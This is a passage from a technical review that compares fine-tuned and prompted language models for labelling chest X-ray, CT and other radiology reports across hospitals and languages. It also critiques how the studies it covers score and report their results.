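| Labeller | Boston, CheXpert rules | Boston, MAPLEZ rules | NIH, MAPLEZ rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestPheNoT 3B | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| ChestPheNoT 1.5B | 84.0 | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| ChestPheNoT 0.5B | 82.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| CheXbert | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| CheXpert rules | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | below 84.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
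| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 56.5 | 59.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 50.8 | 50.1 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompted | 17.9 | 29.2 | 20.3 |

A different labeller scores highest on each set. On the NIH reports, the 3B model leads CheXbert by 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.7). On the Boston reports with MAPLEZ labels, it leads CheXbert by 1.2 points (interval from just below zero to 2.5), but the prompted 72B model scores higher than both. On the original Boston set, CheXbert leads by 3.9 points.

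Comparing each trained model with the same model prompted shows the benefit of training most clearly. Training added 22 to 31 points for the 3B model and 51 to 65 points for the 0.5B model. Even the trained 0.5B model beat the prompted 7B model on every set. For a hospital that can only run a small model, this is strong evidence for training it, even on another hospital's reports.

The comparison with CheXbert is closer. CheXbert does best on the original Boston set even though its labelled training reports came from Stanford. It learned the CheXpert rules directly from radiologists' labels, whereas ChestPheNoT learned them from CheXbert's output. Learning the rules directly seems to have helped CheXbert more than training on reports from the same hospital helped ChestPheNoT.

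ChestPheNoT was trained to imitate CheXbert but can outperform it at the NIH. Similarly, CheXbert slightly outperformed the rules that made its silver labels, even before it was trained on radiologists' labels. A model can't easily learn errors that follow no pattern, and ChestPheNoT also started from a general language model trained on far more varied text than CheXbert was.

Two points of F1 is a small lead in absolute terms, roughly 17 fewer errors in 200 reports if both labellers marked about the same number of findings present. The lead also depends heavily on two findings. By Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' count, 151 of the 439 present findings in the NIH set are support devices and 105 are lung opacities, while only three are edema and one is a fracture. Yu and colleagues don't report scores for individual findings, but CheXbert was especially poor at labelling devices at Massachusetts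 General Hospital, so better handling of tubes and pacemakers could account for the whole lead.

### How merging categories affects the ranking

Yu and colleagues merged some output categories to score all the labellers under MAPLEZ rules. A report that is positive for atelectasis, consolidation, pneumonia, edema or a lung lesion also becomes positive for lung opacity, and pneumonia counts as consolidation. A labeller that confuses pneumonia with consolidation is therefore not penalised, and the scores depend less on telling these findings apart than they do under the CheXpert rules.

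Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of ChestPheNoT's improvement over CheXbert. The prompted 72B model, which was not trained for the task, also scores higher than CheXbert on the Boston reports with MAPLEZ labels. On the NIH reports, under the same merging, the 72B model scores lower than CheXbert, while the trained 3B model still scores higher. Yu and colleagues conclude that a flexible output format can't be the only reason for the 3B model's lead there. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on differences of one or two points.

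Merging also leaves at least one difference between the taxonomies. In the Boston set with MAPLEZ labels, enlarged cardiomediastinum is present in 124 reports and cardiomegaly in 117. When Irvin and colleagues applied the CheXpert rules at Stanford, they got 9,020 positives for enlarged cardiomediastinum and 23,002 for cardiomegaly. The MAPLEZ prompt lists cardiomegaly as one form of enlarged cardiomediastinum, and the annotators apparently did the same. A labeller that follows the CheXpert rules would miss many of the 124 cases, however accurately it applied them. The NIH set has only 22 such cases, which may be why CheXbert scores higher there than on this Boston set.

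### The statuses that a present-only score leaves out

On present findings alone, the 3B model scores about as well at the NIH (84.6) as on the original Boston set (84.2). Yu and colleagues also calculated a status score, the average of the F1 scores for present, absent and uncertain findings. It covers only findings that the annotators gave a status, so it does not penalise a model for labelling a finding that the report never mentions.

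| Labeller | Boston, CheXpert rules | Boston, MAPLEZ rules | NIH, MAPLEZ rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestPheNoT 3B | 89.8 | 67.5 | 58.7 |
| CheXbert | 94.8 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| CheXpert rules | 78.2 | 43.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 65.0 | 51.8 | 47.6 |

The 3B model's score fell 31 points from the original Boston set to the NIH set, and CheXbert's fell 38. The 3B model led CheXbert by 1.8 points on the NIH set, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.5, so the two were effectively tied. The 3B model beat the prompted 72B model on all three sets, by 4.0 to 9.6 points. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.9 points higher than the 3B model on the NIH set, but the interval allows a lead of several points for either model.

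Nearly three-quarters of the drop, for both the 3B model and CheXbert, occurs between the two Boston sets. The hospital is the same, so the main cause must be the labels. The number of findings per report with each status shows how differently the annotators worked:

| Status | Boston, CheXpert rules | Boston, MAPLEZ rules | NIH, MAPLEZ rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Absent | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
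| Uncertain | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The MAPLEZ annotators recorded nearly three times as many absent findings per Boston report, probably because they read a general statement such as "the lungs are clear" as ruling out several findings at once. They marked atelectasis absent in 15% of the 350 Boston reports. Across the whole Boston training collection, the MAPLEZ labeller marks it absent in 19% of cases and CheXbert in 0.4%. For lung opacity, the figures are 31% and 2.4%. ChestPheNoT learned from CheXbert's labels, so it also learned to leave out these absent findings.

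Its NIH results fit this explanation. The published precision and recall imply that the 3B model marked about 107 findings absent, while the annotators marked 354. About 96 of the 107 were correct and had acceptable evidence. The model is usually right when it marks a finding absent, but it misses roughly seven in ten of the absences in the gold labels.

### "Stable" as a kind of uncertainty

Every labeller whose results Yu and colleagues break down by status does worst on uncertain findings. These make up 13% of the gold statuses in the original Boston set and 26% at the NIH, but only 9.8% of the training records. Yu and colleagues say the increase from Boston to the NIH lowers the average. The kind of uncertain case probably matters more than the number, since a larger share doesn't by itself make these cases harder to recognise.

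Yu and colleagues count MAPLEZ's separate "stable" status as uncertain. Of the 280 uncertain labels in the NIH set, 163 are "stable" and 117 indicate doubt. Without the stable ones, the uncertain share would be 13%, the same as on the original Boston set. The Boston set probably contains some stable findings too, because the CheXpert convention treats a stable heart size as uncertain.

Enlarged heart and enlarged cardiomediastinum account for 94 of the 163 stable labels. Atelectasis, consolidation, edema, pleural effusion and pneumothorax have nine each. This suggests that about nine NIH reports contained little more than "no change", and that the annotators marked a whole list of findings as stable in each. A labeller that relies on mentions of particular findings would have nothing to label in such a report.

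Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues scored "stable" as absent and "uncertain" as present, so their F1 scores for CheXbert on these reports aren't comparable with those of Yu and colleagues.

Stable findings also caused a problem when Yu and colleagues tested the quotations. They gave GPT-4.1 a finding, its status and the quoted evidence, without the rest of the report, and asked whether the evidence supported the label. They then calculated an "auditable" F1, which credits a finding only if the status is correct, the quotation can be located in the report and GPT-4.1 accepts it. These are the NIH results:

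| Status | Gold labels | ChestPheNoT 3B, recall | ChestPheNoT 3B, precision | ChestPheNoT 3B, F1 | Qwen2.5-72B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 439 | 81.1 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| Absent | 354 | 27.1 | 89.7 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| Uncertain | 280 | 12.5 | 33.7 | 18.2 | 18.9 |
| Average | | | | 47.5 | 48.2 |

The 3B model nearly matches the 72B model here, while the prompted 7B model averages 39.9. More than 99% of the 3B model's final quotations could be found in the report. GPT-4.1 accepted 89% of the quotations for present findings and 96% for absent findings, but only 42% for uncertain ones.

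About two-thirds of the evidence for uncertain findings was wording such as "unchanged". Such findings are uncertain in the gold labels, but GPT-4.1 was instructed not to treat stability as evidence of uncertainty. If GPT-4.1 followed this instruction every time, even a perfect labeller could get credit for only 117 of the 280 uncertain findings, a recall of 42%. The 18.2 is therefore too low. But the 3B model marked only about 104 findings as uncertain, so its recall would have been at most 37% even if GPT-4.1 had accepted every quotation.

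### How much reinforcement learning adds

The 3B model's lead over CheXbert at the NIH depends on the GRPO stage. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it scored 82.3 for present findings, just below CheXbert's 82.6. GRPO raised its score to 84.6 (interval for the gain: −0.1 to 4.6). GRPO also added 1.5 points on the Boston reports with MAPLEZ labels (0.5 to 2.7) but nothing on the original Boston set. The smaller models gained 2.9 and 1.5 points at the NIH with GRPO, although the 1.5B model's status score there fell by 1.3.

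Yu and colleagues trained each model only once. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test reports, so they measure how much scores might vary with different reports, but not between training runs. A second run could score a point or two higher or lower, and a drop of that size would be enough to erase the lead over CheXbert. Yu and colleagues describe GRPO as an optional refinement and their tests of it as exploratory.

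In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on three small models. They fine-tuned each one on 2,000 Boston reports labelled by GPT-4o, then applied GRPO on the same reports. Their reward weights the average of precision and recall for present findings at 0.8 and the format at 0.2. The format score is zero if the model gives no reasoning or only repeats its list of findings.

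GRPO raised micro-F1 in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. The external test sets were 50 reports from the NIH and 50 from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a public American collection. In the table, the scores for fine-tuning alone are calculated from the published precision and recall. "Reasoning examples" means a further round of fine-tuning, instead of GRPO, on 200 reports with explanations by GPT-4o.

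| Model | Test set | Fine-tuning alone | With GRPO | With reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NIH | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | NIH | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.836 |
| Phi-3 Mini | NIH | 0.611 | 0.689 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MIDRC | 0.895 | 0.967 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MIDRC | 0.670 | 0.661 | 0.792 |
| Phi-3 Mini | MIDRC | 0.530 | 0.535 | 0.562 |

Two of the six external results improved by more than 0.07, and three changed by less than 0.01. GRPO beat the reasoning examples for all three models on the Boston test reports, but the reasoning examples did better in four of six cases on the external reports. That doesn't fit well with ChestPheNoT, where GRPO helped mainly on unfamiliar labels and reports.

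The external sets are also unusually easy to score well on. In the MIDRC set, 98% of the reports are positive for lung opacity, 78% for pleural effusion and 70% for support devices, and almost no other findings are present. A program that gave every report those three labels would score about 0.88, above both smaller models and almost level with the fine-tuned Llama. On the NIH set it would score about 0.75. Llama with GRPO scores 0.967, well above that baseline and above the 0.795 of GPT-4o, which made its training labels. But a test with 50 reports and three common findings is weak evidence of how well a model labels rarer findings.

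Part of the gain may come from the prompt. Wei and colleagues used the same prompt, which included a worked example, for GRPO and testing, but used a different prompt with no example for supervised fine-tuning. GRPO therefore also gave the models practice with the test prompt.

Labelling rules also seem to matter for models that label X-ray images directly. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) describes a small model of this kind. GRPO raised its macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.346 on Stanford images with the same 14 labels as its Boston training data, but the improvement did not carry over to a dataset with different labelling conventions.

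### Simple prompts and older models

The large prompted models in the ChestPheNoT comparison could probably have done better. Each received a general prompt and one worked example, which can't convey every rule about stable hearts or clear lungs. Wording can matter a great deal. On these same NIH reports, the word "infiltrate" improved MAPLEZ's results on consolidation. Yu and colleagues did not run MAPLEZ, citing its different scoring and its need for about 150 GB of graphics memory, compared with 1 to 6 GB for their own models. The comparison shows that a small trained model can match a large one that has a simple prompt, but leaves open whether this holds when the prompt is carefully developed.

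All the reports are in English, and only the 200 from the NIH come from another hospital. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B date from 2024, as does the Qwen2.5 family that Yu and colleagues used to build ChestPheNoT. Newer models may well be better at this task. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, a study of extracting and interpreting measurements from reports, GPT-5-mini was at least 99% accurate on every task, while Llama 3.1 was less accurate on most of them. But those tasks don't involve deciding whether "unchanged" means uncertain.

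*Med-AR* (2026) includes a comparison of seven more recent models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 chest X-ray reports. The comparison measures only how often the models agree with one another, because the reports have no expert labels.

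## One fixed prompt used at six American hospitals and on Chinese reports

A prompt is easier to share than a trained model because it is only text, and one hospital can send it to another without sending model weights or patient data. Two research groups tested how well a prompt works, unchanged, on reports from elsewhere. One group sent its prompt from the Mayo Clinic to five other American institutions. The other wrote its prompt for English reports from Boston and then used it on Chinese ones.

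Average accuracy in the new settings was between 91% and 97% with the better models, but only 66% at one hospital that used an older model. Neither group ran a fine-tuned labeller on the new reports, so these studies can't show whether a prompt loses less accuracy than a fine-tuned model when moved to a new hospital or language.

### From the Mayo Clinic to five other institutions

For *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), six institutions each collected 500 reports, 100 in each of five categories. The categories were liver metastases on abdominal CT, subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) on head CT, cervical spine fracture on CT, progression of a glioma (a brain tumour) on MRI, and pneumonia on chest X-ray. Diagnostic Imaging's *Clinical Applications of LLMs in Radiology* (2025) lists the institutions as the Mayo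 Clinic, Massachusetts General Brigham, Emory University, the Moffitt Cancer Center and the University of California's San Francisco and Irvine campuses.

Researchers developed the prompt at the Mayo Clinic, according to Ridley's *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*. Every site then received the same script. It sent a question about each report to a model running on local computers, accepted only a fixed set of answers such as "Yes" and "No", and compared the model's answers with labels from local investigators.

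The journal abstract describes one common model at all the sites. An earlier conference abstract by Moassefi, Folio and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation*, shows more variety. The script allowed each site to choose its model, and San Francisco also tried GPT-4o. These are the main results for the four sites in the conference table:

| Site | Model | Average accuracy | Range over the five categories |
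|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B, first entry | 0.936 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Mayo Clinic | Llama 3.1 70B, second entry | 0.904 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Massachusetts General | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.932 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Massachusetts General | Llama 3.1 70B, "simple" | 0.912 | 0.66–1.00 |
| San Francisco | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.910 | 0.78–0.99 |
| San Francisco | GPT-4o | 0.926 | 0.77–0.99 |
| San Francisco | Llama 3 | 0.844 | 0.66–0.93 |
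| Emory | Llama 3 70B | 0.657 | 0.41–0.90 |

Llama 3.1 70B did about equally well at three hospitals. Its two Mayo scores differ by three points, which is also the largest difference between any two of the hospitals, so there is no sign that the prompt worked better at the hospital where it was developed.

Emory is the exception, and the reason is unclear. It used Llama 3, the older model, but San Francisco scored only about seven points lower with Llama 3 than with Llama 3.1. Emory's reports were also older and came from a larger group of radiologists, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Running Llama 3.1 on the Emory reports would help separate the effect of the model from that of the reports, but the conference table doesn't include that result.

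Formatting may also have affected the scores. Some models wrote a long explanation instead of the required short answer, and Moassefi and colleagues counted these answers as wrong even though most were correct. At Mayo, a 7-billion-weight Llama model averaged 0.62 and scored 0.04 in one category. A model is very unlikely to be wrong 96% of the time on a question with two or three possible answers, so the script was probably rejecting its output. A version of the same model tuned for question answering averaged 0.95, higher than either Llama 3.1 70B entry, although both abstracts name Llama 3.1 70B as the best model at Mayo.

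Pneumonia was harder to label than fractures or liver metastases. Klenske, reporting on the study for the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting bulletin, attributes this to ambiguous wording in the reports. Pneumonia was also the only one of the five categories that used chest X-ray reports. With 100 reports per category, an accuracy of 0.90 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and each site's investigators made their own reference labels. Small differences between hospitals could therefore come from chance or from differences in how the investigators labelled reports.

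The conference abstract says the approach eliminates the need for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their reports. That claim is too strong, because the study did not compare the prompt with any trained labeller.

### An English prompt on Chinese reports

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed both the language and the hospital in *Ran Score*. They started with 300 reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, and 21 labels, including the 14 from CheXpert. Six thoracic radiologists labelled every report independently, and at least four had to agree on each label. The researchers excluded uncertain cases, which removes one of the main sources of error in the earlier experiments.

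The prompt was written for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. Radiologists reviewed the model's mistakes and revised the prompt by adding synonyms, clarifying vague descriptions and giving positive and negative examples, especially for rare findings. The finished prompt was then used, with no changes for language, on 150 reports from a Chinese teaching hospital and its affiliated community hospitals.

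The averages in this table are calculated from the published accuracies for the individual labels.

| Model | Average accuracy, English | Average accuracy, Chinese | Labels at 95% or more, English | Labels at 95% or more, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.969 | 0.969 | 17 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.977 | 0.957 | 21 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.964 | 0.947 | 15 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
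| GPT-4o-mini | 0.958 | 0.943 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.783 | 0.550 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Four of the five models lost two points or less. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 23, and its accuracy on cardiomegaly in Chinese was 0.153, far below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. A prompt that works in a new language with one model can therefore fail badly with another.

Zhang and colleagues describe the decline for Qwen3-14B as modest, from 17 labels reaching 95% accuracy in English to 16 in Chinese, but the two figures come from different versions of the prompt. The English accuracies match those they report for the model before they added examples of rare findings to the prompt. With the finished prompt, which they say they used on the Chinese reports, all 21 labels reached 95% in English. The average error rate with that prompt was 1.2% in English and 3.1% in Chinese.

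Some of that gap arises because the researchers tuned the prompt on the same 300 English reports they used to test it, which they acknowledge may overestimate its performance. The Chinese set is the study's only independent test of the labeller, so its 3.1% is the better guide to how the prompt would do at another hospital.

With the finished prompt, Qwen3-14B's accuracy dropped most between English and Chinese reports for pneumonia, from 99.0% to 89.3%, and "pleural other", from 99.7% to 90.7%. It fell from 98.3% to 92.0% for lung lesion and from 95.0% to 89.3% for lung opacity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in terminology and narrative style explain the lower scores for pneumonia and lung opacity. Their confidence intervals for the Chinese results are too narrow because they fit a set of 300 reports rather than 150. The interval for lung opacity should be about 83% to 94%.

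The abstract also reports a lead of 15.7 points over CheXbert, but the two labellers weren't run on the same reports. The CheXbert scores are the ones its developers published for a different set of 687 Boston reports, and they match to the third decimal for atelectasis, pneumothorax, "pleural other" and the overall average. Those scores also average over present, absent and uncertain statuses. The lead is therefore poor evidence that the prompt beats a fine-tuned model.

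### Why accuracy flatters a labeller on rare findings

Both studies rely on accuracy, which can look high for a rare finding even if a labeller misses most of the cases. Qwen3-14B's results for pneumothorax, before Zhang and colleagues added the examples, show how large the effect can be. The published scores imply these counts:

| | Labelled present | Labelled absent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 reports with pneumothorax | 2 | 5 |
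| 293 reports without | 0 | 293 |

The model was right on 295 of 300 reports, an accuracy of 98.3%. But it missed five of the seven pneumothoraces, giving a recall of 0.286 and an F1 of 0.444. A program that always answered "absent" would have had an accuracy of 97.7%.

The model did even worse on the label for the trachea and bronchi, where it found one of eight true cases and raised seven false alarms, for an F1 of 0.125. Its accuracy of 95.3% made this one of the 17 English labels that reached 95%, but always answering "absent" would have scored 97.3%.

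The same caution applies to the Chinese results. Consolidation was present in 4% of the 150 reports, or about six, so a program that never reported it would be 96% accurate. Qwen3-14B was 98.7% accurate, which means it made two errors. If both were missed cases, it missed about a third of the reports with consolidation. Zhang and colleagues say that recall for rare abnormalities stayed at 100% in Chinese, which is encouraging, but a sample of this size can contain only a few cases of each.

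Accuracy is more informative for a common finding. Lung opacity was present in 40% of the Chinese reports, so always answering "absent" would be 60% accurate. The 16 errors on lung opacity correspond to an F1 between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the mix of misses and false alarms, compared with 0.917 on the English reports.

After the examples were added to the prompt, macro-F1 on the English reports rose from 0.753 to 0.956, and the model found every pneumothorax. The new prompt may not have caused the whole rise, because either the gold labels or the reports must also have changed between the two measurements. The published precision and recall imply that the number of true "mediastinal other" cases rose from six to 19 and the number of true "pleural other" cases fell from 10 to six.

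### Model size and more languages

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested more models and more kinds of prompt, though mostly on pathology reports. They ran 15 open models with six prompting methods on Dutch reports from Rotterdam, English reports from Leeds and Czech reports from Brno. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the items the models had to extract.

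Model size made little difference, except that the smallest models did much worse. With the best prompting method for each model, those with more than 150 billion weights averaged 0.78, while the 40 to 150 billion and 4 to 40 billion groups both averaged 0.77. The smallest group, which included Gemma 3 4B, averaged 0.57. Models with extra medical training averaged 0.73, below general models less than half their size. Prompted models with 27 billion weights also did clearly better than those with 4 billion on Danish chest X-ray reports.

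The effect of language is harder to isolate. For soft-tissue tumours, the best score was 0.76 on the English reports and 0.70 on the Dutch ones. Human annotators also agreed less on the Dutch reports (0.68) than on the English ones (0.73). The hospital, patients and language all changed together, so the 0.06 difference in scores can't be attributed to the models' weaker Dutch. Spaanderman and colleagues think differences in the data and annotation are a more likely explanation.

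The one radiology task used 948 Dutch reports on patients with suspected or known neurodegenerative disease. The best model scored 0.85 overall, and agreement between two annotators was 0.88. The model did as well as the annotators on whether a report mentioned any brain infarct (0.91, against 0.88 for the annotators) but worse on the number of infarcts in the cerebellum (0.65 against 0.83). Labelling models may therefore be less reliable at counting findings than at detecting them.

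*PARROT*, a dataset by Le Guellec, Adambounou and colleagues (2025), could support much cleaner tests of how language affects labelling. Seventy-six radiologists in 21 countries wrote its 2,658 fictional radiology reports in their usual style, in 13 languages. Because no real patient is involved, anyone can share the reports or send them to an online model. The chest accounts for about a fifth of the body areas they cover.

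Like PadChest-GR, PARROT pairs every non-English report with an English translation, which helps to isolate the effect of language. Its French reports come from Algeria, Canada, France, Ivory Coast, Madagascar and Togo, so they could be used to test how reporting habits affect a labeller when the language stays the same. Le Guellec and colleagues didn't run a labeller on the dataset. They annotated the reports with ICD-10 codes, the international codes for diagnoses, which don't record which findings a radiologist ruled out or left in doubt. Someone would have to add those labels before using the dataset to test a CheXpert-style labeller.

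### How much the wording matters

Adding "infiltrate" to the MAPLEZ prompt greatly changed its results for consolidation, and the runs at Massachusetts General suggest that such effects are easy to miss in an average. The entry marked "simple", presumably a simpler prompt, averaged only two points lower than the standard prompt. But if the table lists the categories in the same order for both, accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.66 in one category and rose from 0.82 to 0.97 in another.

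Averages also hide differences on individual reports. Two prompts can each get 90% of yes-or-no labels right and still give different answers for 20% of them. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures sensitivity to wording by the flip rate, how often a model's answer changes with the prompt. A hospital can calculate this without gold labels, though a stable answer may still be wrong.

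The largest test of wording on radiology reports covers one diagnosis, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). In *Evaluating prompt and data perturbation sensitivity in large language models* (2025), Sorin, Collins and colleagues varied the prompts and text they gave to three versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. They used 11,999 CT reports, of which 10.8% were positive.

Accuracy ranged from 0.953 (about 560 errors) to 0.996 (about 50). The highest recall, 0.997, came from a prompt that Sorin and colleagues had revised after reviewing misclassified reports. Adding examples raised recall to as high as 0.99, while asking the model to reason step by step generally made the results worse. These scores are probably somewhat too high because of how the reference labels were made. An image-analysis program and repeated runs of language models produced the labels, and people reviewed only the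 cases where these disagreed, so an error they all shared would count as correct.

*Large Language Model Sensitivity to Data Perturbations in Radiology Report Classification* (Sorin, Collins and Korfiatis, 2025) found that damaging the text of reports lowered accuracy only modestly. On 2,200 reports, half of them positive, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 fell from 0.967 to 0.932 when 50 words were moved to random positions, and to 0.937 when 120 characters were removed. The next version, Flash-002, fell from 0.984 to 0.975 in both cases. Typing errors are therefore unlikely to explain large drops between hospitals. Changing the model version mattered about as much as damaging the text, since Flash-002 made about half as many errors on clean reports.

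Explaining the labels in the prompt can help more than adding general instructions. Kim, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 either a basic prompt or one with added context about the labelling task (*In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*). On 200 head CT reports, the context raised F1 by 0.66 for "foreign body" and 0.22 for "mass", two labels with ambiguous names, but made little difference to the other labels.

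Breaking the task into smaller questions can also help, as it did for MAPLEZ. Spaanderman and colleagues call this a prompt graph. It ranked first in 37 of their 105 combinations of model and task, while three-example prompting ranked first in 28 and zero-shot prompting in six. The graph took an average of 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 seconds for three-example prompting. The choice of prompting method explained from 0.2% to 35% of the variation in scores, depending on the task, so a hospital can't assume the best method for one set of labels will be best for another.

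### Models released in 2026

Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 all date from 2024, and newer models may need less help from the prompt. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, from October 2026 tests of four models on 86 medical tasks in 20 languages: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.14, and Cloudflare's Clef and Clef-flash, whose weights anyone can download.

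These models take a report and a list of questions and return a probability for every permitted answer. Because they don't write text, they can't produce the long explanations that Moassefi and colleagues had to count as errors. Each model received only the questions and a one-sentence description of the input, without examples.

On findings stated in chest X-ray reports, the best model reached an AUROC of 1.00 after rounding, and Clef reached 0.99 when it ran on a single consumer graphics card. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen report with the finding higher than a randomly chosen one without it. It measures only how well the model ranks reports, so a hospital still has to choose the probability above which a finding counts as present.

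The result closest to report labelling outside English comes from assigning the T stage of lung cancer, which describes the tumour's size and local spread, from CT reports. A prompted model, the best of four tested, had an accuracy of 0.78. The best published result on the same dataset was 0.67, from Japanese BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. However, the BERT models are older and far smaller, and Yang and colleagues picked the best of their four models after seeing the scores. Staging a tumour also differs from listing the findings on a chest X-ray, and direct comparisons of 2026 models with fine-tuned labellers on non-English chest X-ray reports are still missing.

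Newer models still do worse in languages other than English. On 1,089 medical exam questions, all four scored lower in every other language tested. The drop was smallest in German and largest in Yoruba, where it ranged from 20 points for Jev to 39 for Clef-flash. Exam questions test medical knowledge more than careful reading, so the drop on radiology reports could be smaller.

The probabilities may be the most useful part for a hospital with a new kind of report. When Yang and colleagues set aside the lowest-confidence half of the answers, accuracy on text tasks rose from 0.76–0.83 to 0.96–0.99. A hospital could accept the high-confidence labels and send the rest to a person or a slower model. On a sample of 32 text and image tasks, generative models from the same families had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each answer) three to five points higher, but they took 11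 to 76 times as long.

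## Follow-up recommendations, CT and PET reports

Hospitals also want other labels, such as whether a radiologist recommended another scan, or whether a cancer scan revealed an unrelated problem that needs treatment. The results on these tasks mostly resemble those for chest X-rays. Prompted models scored well on reports from elsewhere, and a model fine-tuned at one London hospital lost 13 points of F1 at another. The evidence that prompted models generalize better than fine-tuned ones is weaker here than for chest X-rays, because it comes mainly from one study of follow-up recommendations.

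### Spotting recommendations for follow-up

A radiologist who sees a small lung nodule may recommend another CT in six months, and the patient can come to harm if nobody acts on the recommendation. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Identifying Follow-Up Recommendations*, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 32 methods of finding reports that contain such recommendations. They used 49,769 reports on several types of scan from one large American medical centre, 37,140 of them for training and 10,045 for testing. They gave each method either the findings section or the impression.

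A recurrent network, an older design than BERT that reads text one word at a time, did best on impressions, with an F1 of 0.979 (95% confidence interval 0.976 to 0.982). On the findings section, the best method reached an F1 of only 0.835. Radiologists usually put their recommendations in the impression, so a model given only the findings probably has to predict from the abnormality whether the radiologist made one.

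Xiao and colleagues then tested the methods on impressions from two other expert-labelled sets. One had 2,000 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. The other had 100 CT reports that the original centre produced in January 2024, almost three years after the newest of the main reports. Prompted GPT-4 did best on both, scoring 0.969 on the Boston reports (0.961 to 0.977) and 0.973 on the later CT reports (0.937 to 1.000).

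The abstract doesn't give the recurrent network's scores on these two sets, so the size of the reversal is unknown. The network scored 0.979 at home and less than GPT-4's 0.969 in Boston, so its score fell by at least 0.01. A hospital could accept a drop of that size, but not one of 0.20.

The network's score on its home data may also overstate its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues extracted about two-thirds of the main reports with regular expressions, which are text search patterns. If those patterns also determined the labels, the network could score well by learning them, which would help it much less on reports labelled by experts.

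Prompted models can also beat trained ones when the training and test reports come from the same hospital. In *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025), which used a single collection of reports, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.832 for follow-up status and the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.828. Two simple trained classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, scored 0.776 and 0.775. Agreement between human annotators was 0.846, so the prompted models had little room for improvement.

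A prompted model's F1 can stay almost the same across two sets of reports even when the kind of errors it makes changes. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a Stanford study that used GPT-4, prompted with a few examples, to identify critical findings in reports from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database, and then in 180 chest X-ray reports from Stanford's CheXpert collection. On the second set, GPT-4 missed a much smaller share of critical findings (recall rose from 86.9% to 98.3%), but a larger share of its alerts were false (precision fell from 90.1% to 82.6%). F1 barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.90.

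Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes a study, published in February 2026, that tested an agent built on a language model on 10,000 reports from Parkland, a health system in Dallas. The agent was 98.7% accurate and found about six times as many scans needing follow-up as the existing manual system. Because all the reports came from Parkland, the study doesn't test how well the agent would work elsewhere.

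### CT reports from Duke and Istanbul

Two studies at Duke University show how much a trained model's lead can depend on who made the labels. Duke already had a rule-based labeller for CT reports. D'Anniballe, Tushar and colleagues built it from a dictionary of terms (*Multi-Label Annotation of Chest Abdomen Pelvis Computed Tomography Text Reports*, 2021). It covers four diseases in each of three organ systems: the lungs and pleura, the liver and gallbladder, and the kidneys and ureters.

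Garcia-Alcoser, Tushar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-disease Classification of CT Reports*, trained a recurrent network on 151,431 cases labelled by rules of this kind. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, on two test sets. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Labeller | 85,987 rule-labelled cases | Smaller hand-labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | | 0.94 |
| Recurrent network | 0.95 | 0.91 |
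| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Llama trailed the network by 30 points on the larger set, which was labelled by rules, but by only two on the set labelled by hand. The researchers checked some of the disagreements between Llama and the rules by hand and found many in which Llama was right. Most of the network's lead on the larger set therefore came from reproducing the rules, including their mistakes.

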